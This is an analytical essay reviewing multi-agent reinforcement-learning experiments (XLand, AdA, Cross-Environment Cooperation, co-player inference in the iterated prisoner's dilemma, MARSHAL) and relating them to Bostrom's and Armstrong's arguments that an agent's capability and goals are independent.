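The table below gives a sample of the games, sorted by how the players' goals relate to each other.

| Kind of game | Name | When a player scores | Did the agent ever score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Catch Em All | Five particular objects are near each other | Yes |
| Competitive | King of the Hill | It is the only player on the top floor | Yes |
| Competitive | Capture the Cube | Its own cube and its rival's are both on its base floor | Yes |
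| Mixed | Coop or Not | It satisfies either a cooperative option or a competitive one | Yes |
| Mixed | Choose Wisely | It holds one of three cubes and no other player holds that cube | Yes |
| Solitary | Find Cube | It is near a cube hidden in a complex world | Yes |
| Solitary | Tool Use Climb 1 | It reaches an object on a higher floor by climbing on other objects | No |
| Keeping a player away | Nowhere to Hide | The other player, which never moves, is off its tower | Yes |
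| Bringing a player somewhere | Make Follow Easy | The other player, which follows it, is on a particular floor | No |

A game counted as a "yes" if the agent earned reward in at least one timestep. The agent did so in every cooperative, competitive and mixed game on the full list. It failed only in the three games about bringing another player somewhere and in three single-player tests of navigation or tool use.

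In Coop or Not, the players choose whether to cooperate or compete, so it could have been the most informative game. But Stooke and colleagues do not report which the agent chose, so the "yes" means only that it found one of the two options.

Over all 42 games, the final agent averaged 585 points out of 900. That average includes easy points from games like Stay Where You Spawn, where the agent only has to stay where it started. The games also differ in how many points good players can get. Two perfect partners in Catch Em All could both score for most of the two minutes. In King of the Hill, only one player can score at a time, so two equally good players can average at most 450 each. A lower score in a competitive game therefore doesn't mean that the agent is worse at competing.

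The normalised scores on computer-generated games partly correct for this, and they were higher on more competitive games. They were also higher on games with stricter goals, meaning those with fewer options and more predicates. Strictness is less likely to explain the higher scores on competitive games here than it was for the training games, because the researchers drew equal numbers of evaluation games with each number of options and predicates at each level of competitiveness and balance. The agent improved most on goals that relate two objects, such as bringing a sphere and a pyramid together, and less on goals about the players themselves.

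### What the agent did to its co-players

It is hard to tell from scores how the agent treated other players, so Stooke and colleagues watched the final agents of generations 4 and 5 play some of the hand-written games and described what they saw.

The later agent was usually better than the earlier one at the same kind of behaviour. In Capture the Cube, both agents could reach the rival's base and take its cube, but the earlier one often had trouble finding its way home, and the rival often tagged it. As a hider, the earlier agent moved somewhat randomly, with sudden turns. The later one moved away from the seeker, often up a ramp and across to the far side of a platform, so that the seeker had to go around. As a seeker, the earlier agent stood still once it could see the hider and didn't anticipate that the hider was about to move out of sight, while the later one followed right behind.

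In a game modelled on rock-paper-scissors, a player scores for holding one of three spheres unless the other player holds the same sphere or the one that beats it. Purple beats yellow, yellow beats black and black beats purple. In one version the co-player only tries to hold the yellow sphere, so the agent could score by picking up the purple one and leaving the co-player alone. The generation 4 agent picked up a sphere more or less at random. The generation 5 agent took the yellow sphere from the co-player and kept it while the co-player tried to get it back.

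The more capable agent was the more aggressive one here, although a peaceful choice would have earned it the same reward. It may have stolen because it had not worked out that purple beats yellow and could find no better plan, rather than because it preferred to fight. Either way, a better player will not necessarily find the solution that leaves everyone else in peace.

Stooke and colleagues also list habits that the agent showed across many games. One is to tag another player that is holding an object relevant to the agent's own goal, "irrespective of that player's intention". This is sensible against a rival. But if both players want the pyramid near the sphere and the partner is carrying it there, tagging the partner would only delay them both. The researchers don't say how often the agent did this or whether it did so in fully cooperative games. If it did, it was obstructing its partners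 with a habit that worked well against rivals. That would be understandable, because the agent cannot see its co-player's goal, but it would also mean that the agent adapts to its partners less closely than its scores suggest.

### Thirteen checkpoints of one agent

To find out how social behaviour changed during training, Stooke and colleagues saved a copy of the generation 5 agent every 10 billion steps, for a total of 13 checkpoints. They then had every checkpoint play every other one, and itself, in both player positions. Each of the 169 pairings played 1,000 rounds of each of three games. None of the checkpoints had trained against another.

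All 13 checkpoints come from the training of a single agent. The thousands of rounds make the measurements for that agent precise, but another training run might have produced a different trend. The researchers plot the results without stating percentages, so their text is better evidence for the direction of a change than for its size. The earliest checkpoint probably already had some skill, because the spacing of the checkpoints suggests it was saved after 10 billion steps, when the agent had finished imitating its predecessor.

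The first game was hide and seek, played in 1,000 worlds. Exactly one of the two players scores at every moment, so if an agent improves equally at both roles, its scores against itself don't change. Such improvement shows only in matches between different checkpoints, where later checkpoints did better as both seekers and hiders.

The agent improved at seeking and hiding at different times. Stooke and colleagues treated each checkpoint as a possible choice of seeker or hider and calculated the Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices (or mixtures of choices) from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. At first, the best choice of hider kept moving to the newest checkpoint while the best choice of seeker remained checkpoint 1. Later, the best choice of hider stayed the same while the best choice of seeker moved to newer checkpoints, and the role that was advancing switched several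 times.

In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek experiments, this kind of back-and-forth came from hiders and seekers training against each other. The XLand checkpoints didn't compete with each other in this way, so the researchers suggest that the new strategies came from other games, such as those in which the agent had to see a player with an unrelated goal. The results are good evidence that one network can develop skill in two opposed roles at once. But both roles are competitive, so hide and seek doesn't show whether the agent would help another player.

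### Conflict avoidance

The second game tests whether an agent will stay out of another player's way when it can reach its goal without a fight. The two players have different goals:

- The first player scores if *either* the purple sphere *or* the yellow sphere is on the orange floor.
- The second player scores if the yellow sphere is on the grey floor.

Only the first player has a choice. If it takes the purple sphere, both players can score for the rest of the round, but taking the yellow one deprives the other player of the only sphere it can use. XLand's formula gives this game a competitiveness of 4/7, although the players can avoid all conflict. The researchers placed each player the same distance from both spheres, with all the target floors in view so that neither player had to search.

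Stooke and colleagues found that when each checkpoint of the agent played with a copy of itself, later checkpoints avoided conflict more but scored about the same. When an early checkpoint played with successively later ones, it did not avoid conflict, and its score fell.

The researchers remark that avoidance did not, on average, necessarily increase the agent's reward. Avoidance may still have benefited the agent, because in self-play its co-player was improving too. An agent that contested the yellow sphere would have faced an ever harder fight for it, so avoidance may well be what kept the agent's score constant. The early checkpoint's falling score also suggests this, although that checkpoint was weaker in other respects too. Testing whether the agent showed consideration for the other player without being rewarded for it would require comparing the reward a late checkpoint gets with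 each sphere against the same strong co-player, which the researchers don't report.

The design also has a simpler problem. Stooke and colleagues ran all 1,000 rounds of each pairing for this game in one world (the main text gives 1,000 worlds for every game, but the appendix specifies a single one here), and the free sphere was always purple and the contested one always yellow. The results would look the same if training had given the agent a growing preference for purple spheres, or for whatever lay in that part of the room. They could have ruled this out by also running a version in which the second player needed the purple sphere, but they describe only the one game.

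A faster co-player could also produce some apparent avoidance by taking the yellow sphere before the first player gets there. But the early checkpoint kept contesting the sphere against the same fast co-players, so the later checkpoints' own choices must also have changed. However, the generation 5 agent stole the yellow sphere in the rock-paper-scissors game when it could have taken the purple one, so the change was evidently not a general policy of leaving contested objects alone.

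### The game of Chicken

The third game is a version of Chicken, named after the dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each player would like to keep going while the other swerves, but if both keep going they crash. Game theorists call swerving "cooperate" and keeping going "defect"; Stooke and colleagues also speak of collaborating and dominating. They intended these payoffs, with the agent's first and the co-player's second:

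| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player dominates |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Agent dominates** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The researchers ran one round in each of 1,000 worlds for each pairing. The longer a checkpoint had trained, the more it collaborated with a copy of itself. When it played with a checkpoint from very early in training, it tended to dominate. The researchers suggested that this was because cooperation works only if both sides are capable of it. DeepMind's public summary mentioned only the increased collaboration between copies, so a reader could easily conclude that training had made the agent more cooperative in general.

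Even going by its payoffs alone, this is a mild form of Chicken. In the usual version, a player who swerves does worse if the other keeps going than if both swerve. Here a player who cooperates gets 1 whether the other cooperates or dominates. The players also earn more in total when one dominates and the other cooperates (3 points) than when both cooperate (2 points). The remaining dilemma is whether to try for 2 by dominating and risk getting 0 if the other player does the same.

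XLand cannot pay out the 2, however, because its reward never exceeds 1 per timestep. Stooke and colleagues represented the 2 by giving a dominating player two different ways to earn the same single point. Each player's goal has three options:

1. *Cooperate*: the other player sees the yellow pyramid, there is a clear line between the yellow cube and the yellow sphere, and there is no clear line between the black pyramid and the purple pyramid.
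2. *Dominate with black*: the player sees the yellow pyramid, the other player does not, and there is a clear line between the black cube and the black sphere.
3. *Dominate with purple*: the same as option 2, but with the purple cube and the purple sphere.

Write c, d₁ and d₂ for the truth values, 1 or 0, of the three options. XLand's reward rule is then equivalent to

r = min(c + d₁ + d₂, 1)

When a player dominates successfully, d₁ and d₂ can both be 1. Their sum is 2, as intended, but the rule cuts it back to 1. Suppose that the objects stand so that all the line-of-sight conditions between them are met. The rewards then depend only on who is looking at the yellow pyramid:

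| Who sees the yellow pyramid | Options met for the agent | Agent's reward | Options met for the co-player | Co-player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the agent | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the co-player | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A player no longer gains by dominating, because it earns 1 per timestep whether it looks at the pyramid alone or with the other player. If both try to dominate, they no longer crash. Both look at the pyramid, which prevents each from meeting options 2 and 3, but each also meets the main condition of the other's option 1, so both score. With this arrangement of objects, the players have no conflict and need only one of them to keep the pyramid in view.

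The game becomes a pure contest when the conditions between objects in option 1 fail and those in option 2 or 3 hold, because a player then scores only by seeing the pyramid while the other doesn't. Option 1 is also harder to meet by luck, because it requires two facts about the objects and each of the others requires only one. If every line between objects were clear half the time, independently of the rest, the object conditions for cooperating would hold a quarter of the time, and those for at least one way of dominating would hold three-quarters of the time. A player that leaves the objects where they are may therefore score on more timesteps by dominating. But it never gets more than one point per timestep, so a pair of players that can arrange the objects has nothing to gain from domination.

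The researchers do not report how the objects were arranged in the 1,000 worlds or how often players moved them, so it is unclear in how many rounds a player could have earned more reward by not collaborating. Players that collaborated may not have given up any reward to do so.

The labels "collaborate" and "dominate" are also hard to interpret, because Stooke and colleagues don't explain how they sorted the rounds into the two kinds. The natural method would be to check which options a player satisfied, but then the same behaviour could get either label, depending on what the other player is looking at. For example, a checkpoint might always find the yellow pyramid and watch it, whoever its co-player is. If it were paired with a copy of itself, both players would watch the pyramid, so it would satisfy option 1 and count as collaborating. If it were paired with a weak checkpoint that rarely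 finds the pyramid, it would satisfy options 2 and 3 and count as dominating.

Such a checkpoint would produce both reported trends without ever choosing how to treat another player. Stooke and colleagues give a similar explanation, that cooperation needs two capable players, but they also say that the collaborative solution "becomes preferred" between equals. To show a preference, they would need rounds in which a player could have earned more reward by dominating an equally skilled co-player and did not. The Chicken experiment shows that the outcome depends on the skill of both players. But it is a weak social dilemma, because the rewards seldom forced the agent to choose between its own score and the other player's.

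### A change of goal during play

A within-agent comparison usually puts the same network into two separate rounds. Stooke and colleagues changed the agent's goal during play, which tests more directly whether the network can drop one goal and take up another. Each goal in their 500 tasks had one predicate, and the agent had a full 900 timesteps for the second goal. It scored almost exactly as well as an agent with its memory erased, so it cannot have pursued the old goal long enough to noticeably affect its score.

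This is clear evidence about goals, but the co-players in all 500 tasks stood still. The researchers chose this to keep the test simple, so the agent had nobody to work with before its goal changed and nobody to oppose afterwards. With an active co-player, they could have turned a partner into a rival by changing the agent's goal from bringing the pyramid and sphere together to keeping them apart. The agent would then have remembered a co-player whose actions had increased its reward but now reduced it. Adapting to this would be harder than looking for a new object while the co-player stands still, and the agent's smooth change of goal is not evidence that it could do so.

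### The failure to lead a follower

The agent had clear difficulty with social tasks that required getting another player to a certain place. In Make Follow Easy, the follower's goal is to be near the agent, so leading it to the right floor would have rewarded them both. The agent failed this task and a harder version in which the floor is higher and smaller. It also failed Sheep Herder, where it had to make the other player stand near certain objects.

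The agent did much better at keeping other players away from places. It scored in King of the Hill, in Nowhere to Hide, and in Keep Tagging, where it has to stop another player from holding objects or touching a floor. This difference is less surprising given the tools in XLand. A player can remove another with one use of a tagging gadget, and pushing also works immediately, but no gadget brings a player to a chosen spot. Stooke and colleagues say the agent failed because it lacked theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want or intend, and because it didn't experiment with co-players.

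The agent used trial and error with objects but not with other players. In the puzzle with three cubes, it moved the cubes around for most of a minute, stopping to look at the result, until it happened on an arrangement that worked. Then it left them alone.

The agent's failure in Make Follow Easy is more likely to reflect a lack of skill than an unwillingness to cooperate, although the score alone could suggest either. The outcome it missed was good for both players, so it was missing its own reward too. The effect of finetuning, or further training of the finished network on one particular task, supports this explanation. After half an hour of plain reinforcement learning, without the task filter or the population of agents, the agent scored consistently. Those 100 million steps added only about a two-thousandth to its experience.

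The researchers gave the agent the same short training on a range of the hand-written games. Its average score rose from 39% of the 900-point maximum to 77%. Networks trained from scratch for the same 100 million steps averaged 9% and never scored in most of the games.

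## Cooperation in DeepMind's Adaptive Agent and in later multi-game training

The first XLand agent did not experiment with other players, and its memory lasted for a single two-minute round, so it could not learn from a failed attempt. In 2023 DeepMind trained the Adaptive Agent (AdA) to get better at an unfamiliar task over several attempts. Most experiments with AdA had only one player, but for one experiment the researchers trained a separate version that also played with a partner.

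### How AdA improves without changing its weights

AdA attempts each task several times in a row. Each attempt, called a trial, lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. The world then resets, but AdA keeps its memory. Its network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, which can look back over a stored record of earlier moments. AdA's record covers about 1,800 timesteps, or six of the longest trials. AdA also receives its reward from the previous timestep as an input, so it can connect its actions with their rewards. The first XLand agent's policy did not receive this input.

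During training, reinforcement learning adjusts AdA's weights over many such series of one to six trials, which favours networks that use information from earlier trials. The weights stay fixed after training, so if AdA does better on the fifth trial of a new task than on the first, the improvement must come from its memory. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Agents have more to discover in XLand 2.0 than in the original XLand because of its production rules, which make some objects disappear and others appear when a condition is met. In a test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube, but none exists at first. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. With only one or two trials, AdA tries different combinations and sometimes reaches a dead end. With more trials, it finds the right pair more reliably and collects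 the cube faster. DeepMind also gave 30 hand-written single-player tasks to 100 people, and AdA's median score rose over repeated trials about as quickly as theirs.

### Training AdA with a partner

The version of AdA that played with a partner had 533 million parameters, or weights, and trained for 70 billion steps. Half of its tasks had one player and half had two. As *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* explains, a program made each two-player game out of a single-player one:

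1. It sampled a goal and a chain of one to four production rules that lead to it, along with useless objects and rules that lead to dead ends.
2. It replaced some references to the first player, in the goal or the rules, with references to the second.
3. It gave the second player a copy of the goal.
4. It chose separately which rules to hide from the second player, so that one player might know a rule that the other had to discover.

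Both players have the same goal, so they always score at the same moments, and every one of these games has a competitiveness of 0 by XLand's formula. This holds even when the goal appears to favour one player. In Irreversible Production for Two, for example, both players score when the first player holds a yellow sphere, so the second player earns reward by helping to make an object it never has to hold.

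AdA's co-players were earlier copies of itself. The pool started with a player that acts at random, and the training system added a snapshot of AdA every 500 million steps, or about 140 over the whole run. AdA therefore practised with partners of very different skill, though nearly all came from the same run. The system also replayed the tasks on which AdA had predicted its own reward least accurately in the final trial, and it treated the co-player as part of the task.

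### What the partner contributed

The researchers tested this agent on 1,000 new tasks, with a copy of itself as the partner in the two-player ones. When they allowed more trials, its score in the last trial improved on almost 90% of the tasks.

To find out whether the partner was any use, they compared two copies of AdA playing together with one copy playing alongside a partner that acts at random. They used the 216 test tasks that one player could solve alone and whose goals and rules mention no player. For the random partner, they ran each task with AdA in both player positions and kept the better score, which slightly favours AdA without a competent partner. Two copies still did better by a large margin, both on the first trial and after several. (The researchers present these scores as curves and state no figures for them.)

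They conclude that the two copies were dividing the labour. The comparison supports this less firmly than it seems to, because a random partner in XLand 2.0 may bump into the wrong object, trigger a dead-end rule and make the task unsolvable. Some of the margin may come from this harm, so a motionless partner would have been a better control. Two players searching separately will also tend to find a hidden rule sooner than one, even if they ignore each other.

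Watching the agents play gives better evidence for division of labour. DeepMind wrote 28 two-player tasks by hand, many of which need both players. In Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly, an opaque wall separates the players, who must pass three objects across it in a particular order. In Lemon Eater and Maker, only the second player can turn purple spheres yellow and only the first can consume the yellow ones, which earns both players a reward. Some tasks imitate the cooking game Overcooked, with a shared space where players easily block each other.

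In the early trials the two copies explored, sometimes together and sometimes apart. Once they found a solution, they shortened their routes, split up the steps and coordinated their movements. In the two tasks for which the researchers published detailed results, Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly and Irreversible Production for Two, average scores rose with the number of trials. The weights did not change between trials, so the pair learned to work together during play. By contrast, the first XLand agent needed half an hour of further training to learn to lead a follower.

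AdA never played a competitive game. The researchers limited its two-player tasks to fully cooperative ones because these pose their own problem. There are often several good ways to share the work, and the players have to settle on the same one. The experiment therefore doesn't show one network switching between cooperation and competition, and it can't show whether AdA's helpfulness depends on the reward, because its score and its partner's were always identical. It shows that AdA became more skilled at cooperating while the incentive to cooperate stayed at its maximum.

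AdA's partner in these tests was also a copy of itself. Two copies can coordinate well by following a shared convention that an unfamiliar partner would not have learned.

### Many games with one partner

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) prepared an agent for unfamiliar partners by training it only with itself and varying the game. Another approach is to train the agent with many different partners.

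Let S(p, a, m) be the score when agent a plays game m with partner p. Training with varied partners looks for the agent that maximises

average over partners p of S(p, a, m), with the game m fixed

while Jha and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Cooperation or CEC, maximises

average over games m of S(a, a, m)

CEC can help agents cooperate with partners they didn't train with, which is surprising because its formula doesn't include such partners. A small game shows how. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points when they stand on different green squares. They lose a point for each step. The fixed version has two equally good solutions, with the red player going up and the blue player down, or the reverse. Two copies of an agent that train together on this grid will settle on one solution, and neither then gains by trying the other. If one of them is paired with a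 partner from a different training run that settled on the other solution, both players head for the same square.

Training with many partners teaches an agent to go up when the other goes down, but only on that grid. Jha and colleagues moved the players and the green squares at random for each round. A fixed sequence of moves no longer works, so the agent has to learn a rule based on where everyone is, and such a rule also works more often with unfamiliar partners. The agent trained this way, CEC, had never seen the original grid, but it scored 0.931 there with unfamiliar partners, on a normalised scale where a player that always responds perfectly would score 0.955.

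Jha and colleagues then moved to a simple version of Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot and deliver the soup for a shared reward. Earlier research had used five kitchens. The new generator can produce about 10¹⁷, and the researchers held the original five out of CEC's training. They compared CEC with plain self-play and two methods that add variety to the partner:

- *Fictitious Co-Play* (FCP) trains an agent with a population of partners saved at different stages of their own training.
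- *E3T* makes the partner act partly at random and trains a part of the network to predict what the partner will do.

Every method got 3 billion steps of training. In 100 new kitchens, FCP and E3T scored zero with unfamiliar partners, while CEC scored above zero. The other agents had each trained in a single kitchen and had little chance to learn how to cook in another, which makes this gap less remarkable. The five original kitchens are a harder test for CEC, because the other methods had trained there and it had not. Jha and colleagues report that CEC still did better with unfamiliar partners on average. Their significance test for these kitchens uses a version of CEC with extra training in each kitchen, and compares it only with self-play and FCP. The extra training made CEC worse in new kitchens, so it could easily lose some of what it had learned.

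The researchers also had 80 people play with the agents, 40 in each of two kitchens. CEC scored higher than FCP but lower than E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. But people rated CEC as the better partner. They found it less frustrating and more adaptable, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues noticed that it got out of people's way even when this might lower the score, and suggest it had learned a general norm of avoiding collisions.

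Of the results in this section, this habit comes closest to a social disposition, because it seems to carry over to places where it reduces the agent's reward. It probably began as a useful skill, since two cooks who block each other both lose time in almost any kitchen. It is also consistent with plain caution about obstacles. Testing whether the agent was being considerate would require a kitchen where the other cook is a rival and giving way helps that cook win, and CEC never trained or played in one. Jha and colleagues write that nobody has properly studied whether similar training could produce a machine able to harm unfamiliar people across many settings. Their explanation of why CEC works would apply to such training too, since variety prevents an agent from memorising one map whatever behaviour is rewarded.

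### One game with many partners

In all of these games, what is good for one player is good for both, so the difficulty is learning how to cooperate. When each player can gain at the other's expense, an agent may know how to cooperate and still have a reason not to.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of conflict in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores more in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. In this experiment, each pair played 100 consecutive rounds. Agents that learn this game independently by reinforcement learning commonly end up always defecting.

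Weis and colleagues at Google kept the game fixed and varied the partners. A learning agent played half its matches with another learning agent and half with a simple program. Each program consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Some programs reward cooperation, and others can be exploited without consequence. The researchers drew the probabilities at random and did not tell the agent what kind of partner it had, so it could find out only from the moves.

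The learning agents came to cooperate with each other, though each maximised only its own reward. This happened with two learning algorithms, one of them standard. The researchers then removed each part of this design separately. When learning agents met only each other, they ended in mutual defection. They also defected when the researchers told them at the start which program they faced, or that they faced another learner.

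It is odd that giving an agent *more* information should destroy cooperation. Weis and colleagues explain it by building up the mechanism one step at a time:

1. They trained an agent with the random programs alone. It learned to work out within a match how its partner responds, and to change to whatever paid best against that partner.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The newcomer learned extortion, a way of playing in which the victim's best reply is to cooperate more while the extorter takes the larger share. This works only on a victim that adapts.
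3. They let two extorters train against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative during the match, and the changes to their weights then reinforced this. The pair ended up cooperating.

An agent that knows from the start whom it faces doesn't need to adapt during the match. If it doesn't adapt, other agents can't extort it, and the pressure towards cooperation disappears.

This mechanism doesn't require either agent to value the other's reward. The agents cooperate because each has learned to respond to pressure and to apply it. The same network would presumably still exploit a program that always cooperates, because half of its training rewarded it for doing so. An observer who saw only its matches with other learners might wrongly conclude that it is kind.

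Varying the games and varying the partners had different effects in Jha's and Weis's experiments. In Jha and colleagues' kitchens, the partners all shared the goal of making soup, and varying the kitchen taught the agent skills that did not depend on one partner's habits. In Weis and colleagues' dilemma, the agent chose between two moves, and varying the partners changed which move had the higher payoff. Neither experiment varied the payoffs themselves, as XLand did.

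Mutual extortion also could not have worked in the same way in XLand, because the final agent's co-players had fixed weights. AdA trained with frozen snapshots of itself, and in its shared-goal games neither player could extort a larger share.

### Language models trained on both kinds of game

A recent project did train one network on cooperative and competitive games and test it on both. In 2025 Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, described reinforcement learning for Qwen3-4B, a small language model with 4 billion parameters. Their "generalist" played three games against or with itself:

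- Tic-Tac-Toe, which is competitive and hides nothing from the players;
- Kuhn Poker, a tiny version of poker, which is competitive and hides the opponent's card;
- Mini Hanabi, a reduced version of a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own, give each other hints and share a point for each card they play correctly.

The researchers then tested the model on these games and on a harder game related to each: Connect Four, Leduc Hold'em and Simple Hanabi. Its opponents in the competitive games were search programs or players using an equilibrium strategy, and its partner in Hanabi was a copy of itself. The researchers also trained a version on only the two competitive games, and repeated the full training with an 8-billion-parameter model. The scores below run from 0 for the worst performance observed to 100 for the best possible.

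| Game | Kind | 4B model, trained on both kinds | 4B model, competitive games only | 8B model before training | 8B model, trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | Competitive | 53 | 49 | 48 | 54 |
| Kuhn Poker | Competitive | 40 | 48 | 33 | 44 |
| Mini Hanabi | Cooperative | 54 | 24 | 27 | 55 |
| Connect Four | Competitive, new | 20 | 18 | 10 | 22 |
| Leduc Hold'em | Competitive, new | 55 | 30 | 7 | 54 |
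| Simple Hanabi | Cooperative, new | 37 | 11 | 5 | 37 |

So one set of weights can improve at both cooperative and competitive games, including games it did not train on. Yuan and colleagues also conclude that a model needs cooperative games to learn cooperative skills, since the model trained without them did badly at Hanabi. Their results for models trained on a single game make this doubtful. A model trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe scored 50 in Mini Hanabi and 30 in Simple Hanabi, and one trained only on Kuhn Poker scored 45 and 29. The model trained only on Mini Hanabi did not do much better, scoring 56 and 34. It is unclear why training on one competitive game should help a model at Hanabi nearly as much as training on Hanabi itself, while training on two together helps far less.

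Part of the answer may be that these scores measure more than cooperation. The Tic-Tac-Toe model lost about 10% of its Mini Hanabi games and 14% of its Simple Hanabi games because its answers were too long. When the researchers trained it without a length penalty, it lost 20% of its Mini Hanabi games this way and its score fell from 50 to 38. A model can therefore score higher at Hanabi by learning to finish its answers.

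Co-players mattered here too. Yuan and colleagues trained some models against a fixed expert opponent instead of a copy of themselves. The model trained this way on Tic-Tac-Toe got better at that game, but its Mini Hanabi score dropped from 50 to 35. The one trained on Kuhn Poker scored zero in every other game. A model playing against a copy of itself keeps facing new situations because the copy improves as it does, while a narrow set of replies can be enough to beat a fixed opponent.

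Yuan and colleagues also tested the generalist in two systems where several copies of a model answer maths and science questions together. Average accuracy rose from 72% to 76% when the copies debated each other, and from 79% to 82% when they collaborated. The researchers treat the debate as a competitive setting, but accuracy measures whether the group reaches the right answer, so a debater that wins the argument for a wrong answer lowers the score. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model treats someone who must lose for it to gain.

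Unlike XLand's agent, Qwen3 is a language model that had learned from human writing before its game training, and it could have learned to cooperate from that writing. The 8B model could already play every game in the table to some extent before the game training, which was short, at 200 weight updates.

The model also has less to work out than XLand's agent did, because the Tic-Tac-Toe instructions state in plain English that it is competing with another player and should try to win. XLand's agent received no such information.

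None of these later agents trained on as wide a range of games as XLand's. AdA met a vast number of worlds and rules, but its partner always shared its goal. CEC's kitchens varied only in layout, and Weis and colleagues' agents played only one dilemma. Yuan and colleagues' generalist played both cooperative and competitive games, but it trained on just three, which differ in almost everything else as well as in their payoffs. Yuan and colleagues' six games include nothing like negating a partner's goal in XLand. The closest equivalent would be a version of Hanabi in which one player scores when the other plays a wrong card.

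## The view that the agents show capability and disposition to be independent

In XLand, one set of weights played both a rival who pushed others off a hilltop and a player who scored in a shared collecting task. One way to read this is that capability and social disposition are independent, so that knowing how skilled an agent is tells us nothing about whether it will help, harm or ignore others. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

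1. One network with fixed weights plays every game, so it brings the same capability to each.
2. Its skills in perception, navigation and handling objects serve every game, whatever the players' goals.
3. When the goals change, its behaviour towards co-players changes from help to opposition.
4. It learned without human data, so it cannot have copied a friendly or hostile leaning from people.
5. Therefore, an agent's skill does not fix how it treats others.

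On this view, a single network that raises a co-player's reward in one game and lowers it in another is enough to show that skill does not determine how an agent treats others. If it did, an agent with constant skill would treat them the same way in every game.

But "skill does not fix treatment" is a weaker claim than "skill and treatment are independent". Suppose, for simplicity, that how well an agent treats a co-player is the sum of two effects:

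treatment = a × (how far the players' goals agree) + b × (capability)

Comparing one network across games holds capability constant, so it can show that an agent's goals affect how it treats others, but it can't measure the effect of capability. If capability had a positive effect, more capable agents would treat others somewhat better on average, but each would still switch between helping and opposing them as its goals changed.

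The best evidence for the second premise is the finetuning experiment. The trained network learned unfamiliar games far faster than networks that started from scratch, so its earlier learning was useful for quite different goals. Stooke and colleagues also recorded the network's internal activity over 30,000 rounds and checked which facts they could read from it with at least 80% accuracy. They could tell whether the agent was holding an object from the part that tracks the scene, but not from the part that encodes the goal. (Some of this follows from the wiring, since the goal encoder never receives the picture.)

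The third premise has uneven support. Stooke and colleagues saw the agent push rivals away and steal from them, but the evidence that it helps others is mostly that it scored in cooperative games, where it may have done much of the work alone. They also never published the cleanest comparison, which would keep the world and the co-player the same and negate only the agent's goal. The premise is still plausible if "help" just means acting in a way that raises the co-player's reward.

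The fourth premise rules out only one source of a social leaning. The agent could have acquired a leaning from its training games, which became more competitive over time. Its habit of tagging anyone who holds an object it needs may be such a leaning, if the agent also tags its partners.

Few commentators, if any, have drawn this lesson from XLand. In 2021 they mostly discussed how general the agent was and how soon larger versions might become dangerous, and Stooke and colleagues do not mention Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Applying it to XLand is therefore an inference from the experiments, though a natural one, because a philosophical argument that goals are exchangeable already existed.

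### Armstrong's argument for exchangeable goals

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), defends a narrower version of Bostrom's thesis. He thinks the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, like Bostrom's example of a mind that wants to be stupid. Other goals are too complex, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check. Armstrong sets both kinds aside and claims that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any other final goal. He doesn't try to show that goals and intelligence vary freely as an agent develops.

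Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical recipe for an agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. Any measurable goal can be turned into such a signal. No computer could run AIXI, so he imagines an agent with AIXI's impossible resources and some goal G designing the most effective agent for G that could physically exist. The result would be a highly capable real-world agent with goal G. The designer doesn't have to exist, because the argument only concerns whether the agent it designs is possible.

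Anyone who denies the thesis for some goal G must accept three strong claims: that this designer would fail, that a human society with a million years and huge resources would also fail, and that no pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient agent to pursue G. XLand bears on the last claim, because Stooke and colleagues trained one network there to bring objects together when that was its goal and to keep them apart when its goal was the negation. So a suitable pattern of reinforcement learning exists for many pairs of opposite goals, at least at the agent's modest level of skill.

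Armstrong then asks what people could build. In the simplest design, a program contains a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and a separate planner that looks for actions whose results score highly. Replacing the formula gives the same planner a new goal. Armstrong considers the thesis trivially true for such designs and moves on to neural networks and other systems that have no separate formula to replace. XLand's agent falls between the two. It is a neural network, but training gave it something close to a replaceable goal. Unlike a utility function, XLand's goal description doesn't score outcomes for a planner, and the network had to learn what to do with each description.

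For the harder designs, Armstrong offers several ways to extend the range of goals:

- Start from human motives, which already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and push them further with reinforcement.
- Build an "anti-agent", whose only aim is to frustrate the plans of some other agent.
- Combine a capable agent with a simple overseer that punishes it whenever it fails to pursue G. Armstrong compares this to holding a gun to someone's head, which changes what they do but not how able they are.

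He thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable when applied to superhuman systems. The opposing view, which he calls convergence, holds that every superintelligence designed by humans would end up with one of a few goals. This could be true only if designers who knew about the danger and tried to preserve a different goal always failed.

He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about the world. A human-level agent with goal G could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to, then choose the one that best serves G. Together they would form a superintelligent system with goal G, so anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that people could build oracles. The recurrent core in XLand's network resembles the oracle in a very limited way, since it tracks the scene without receiving the goal.

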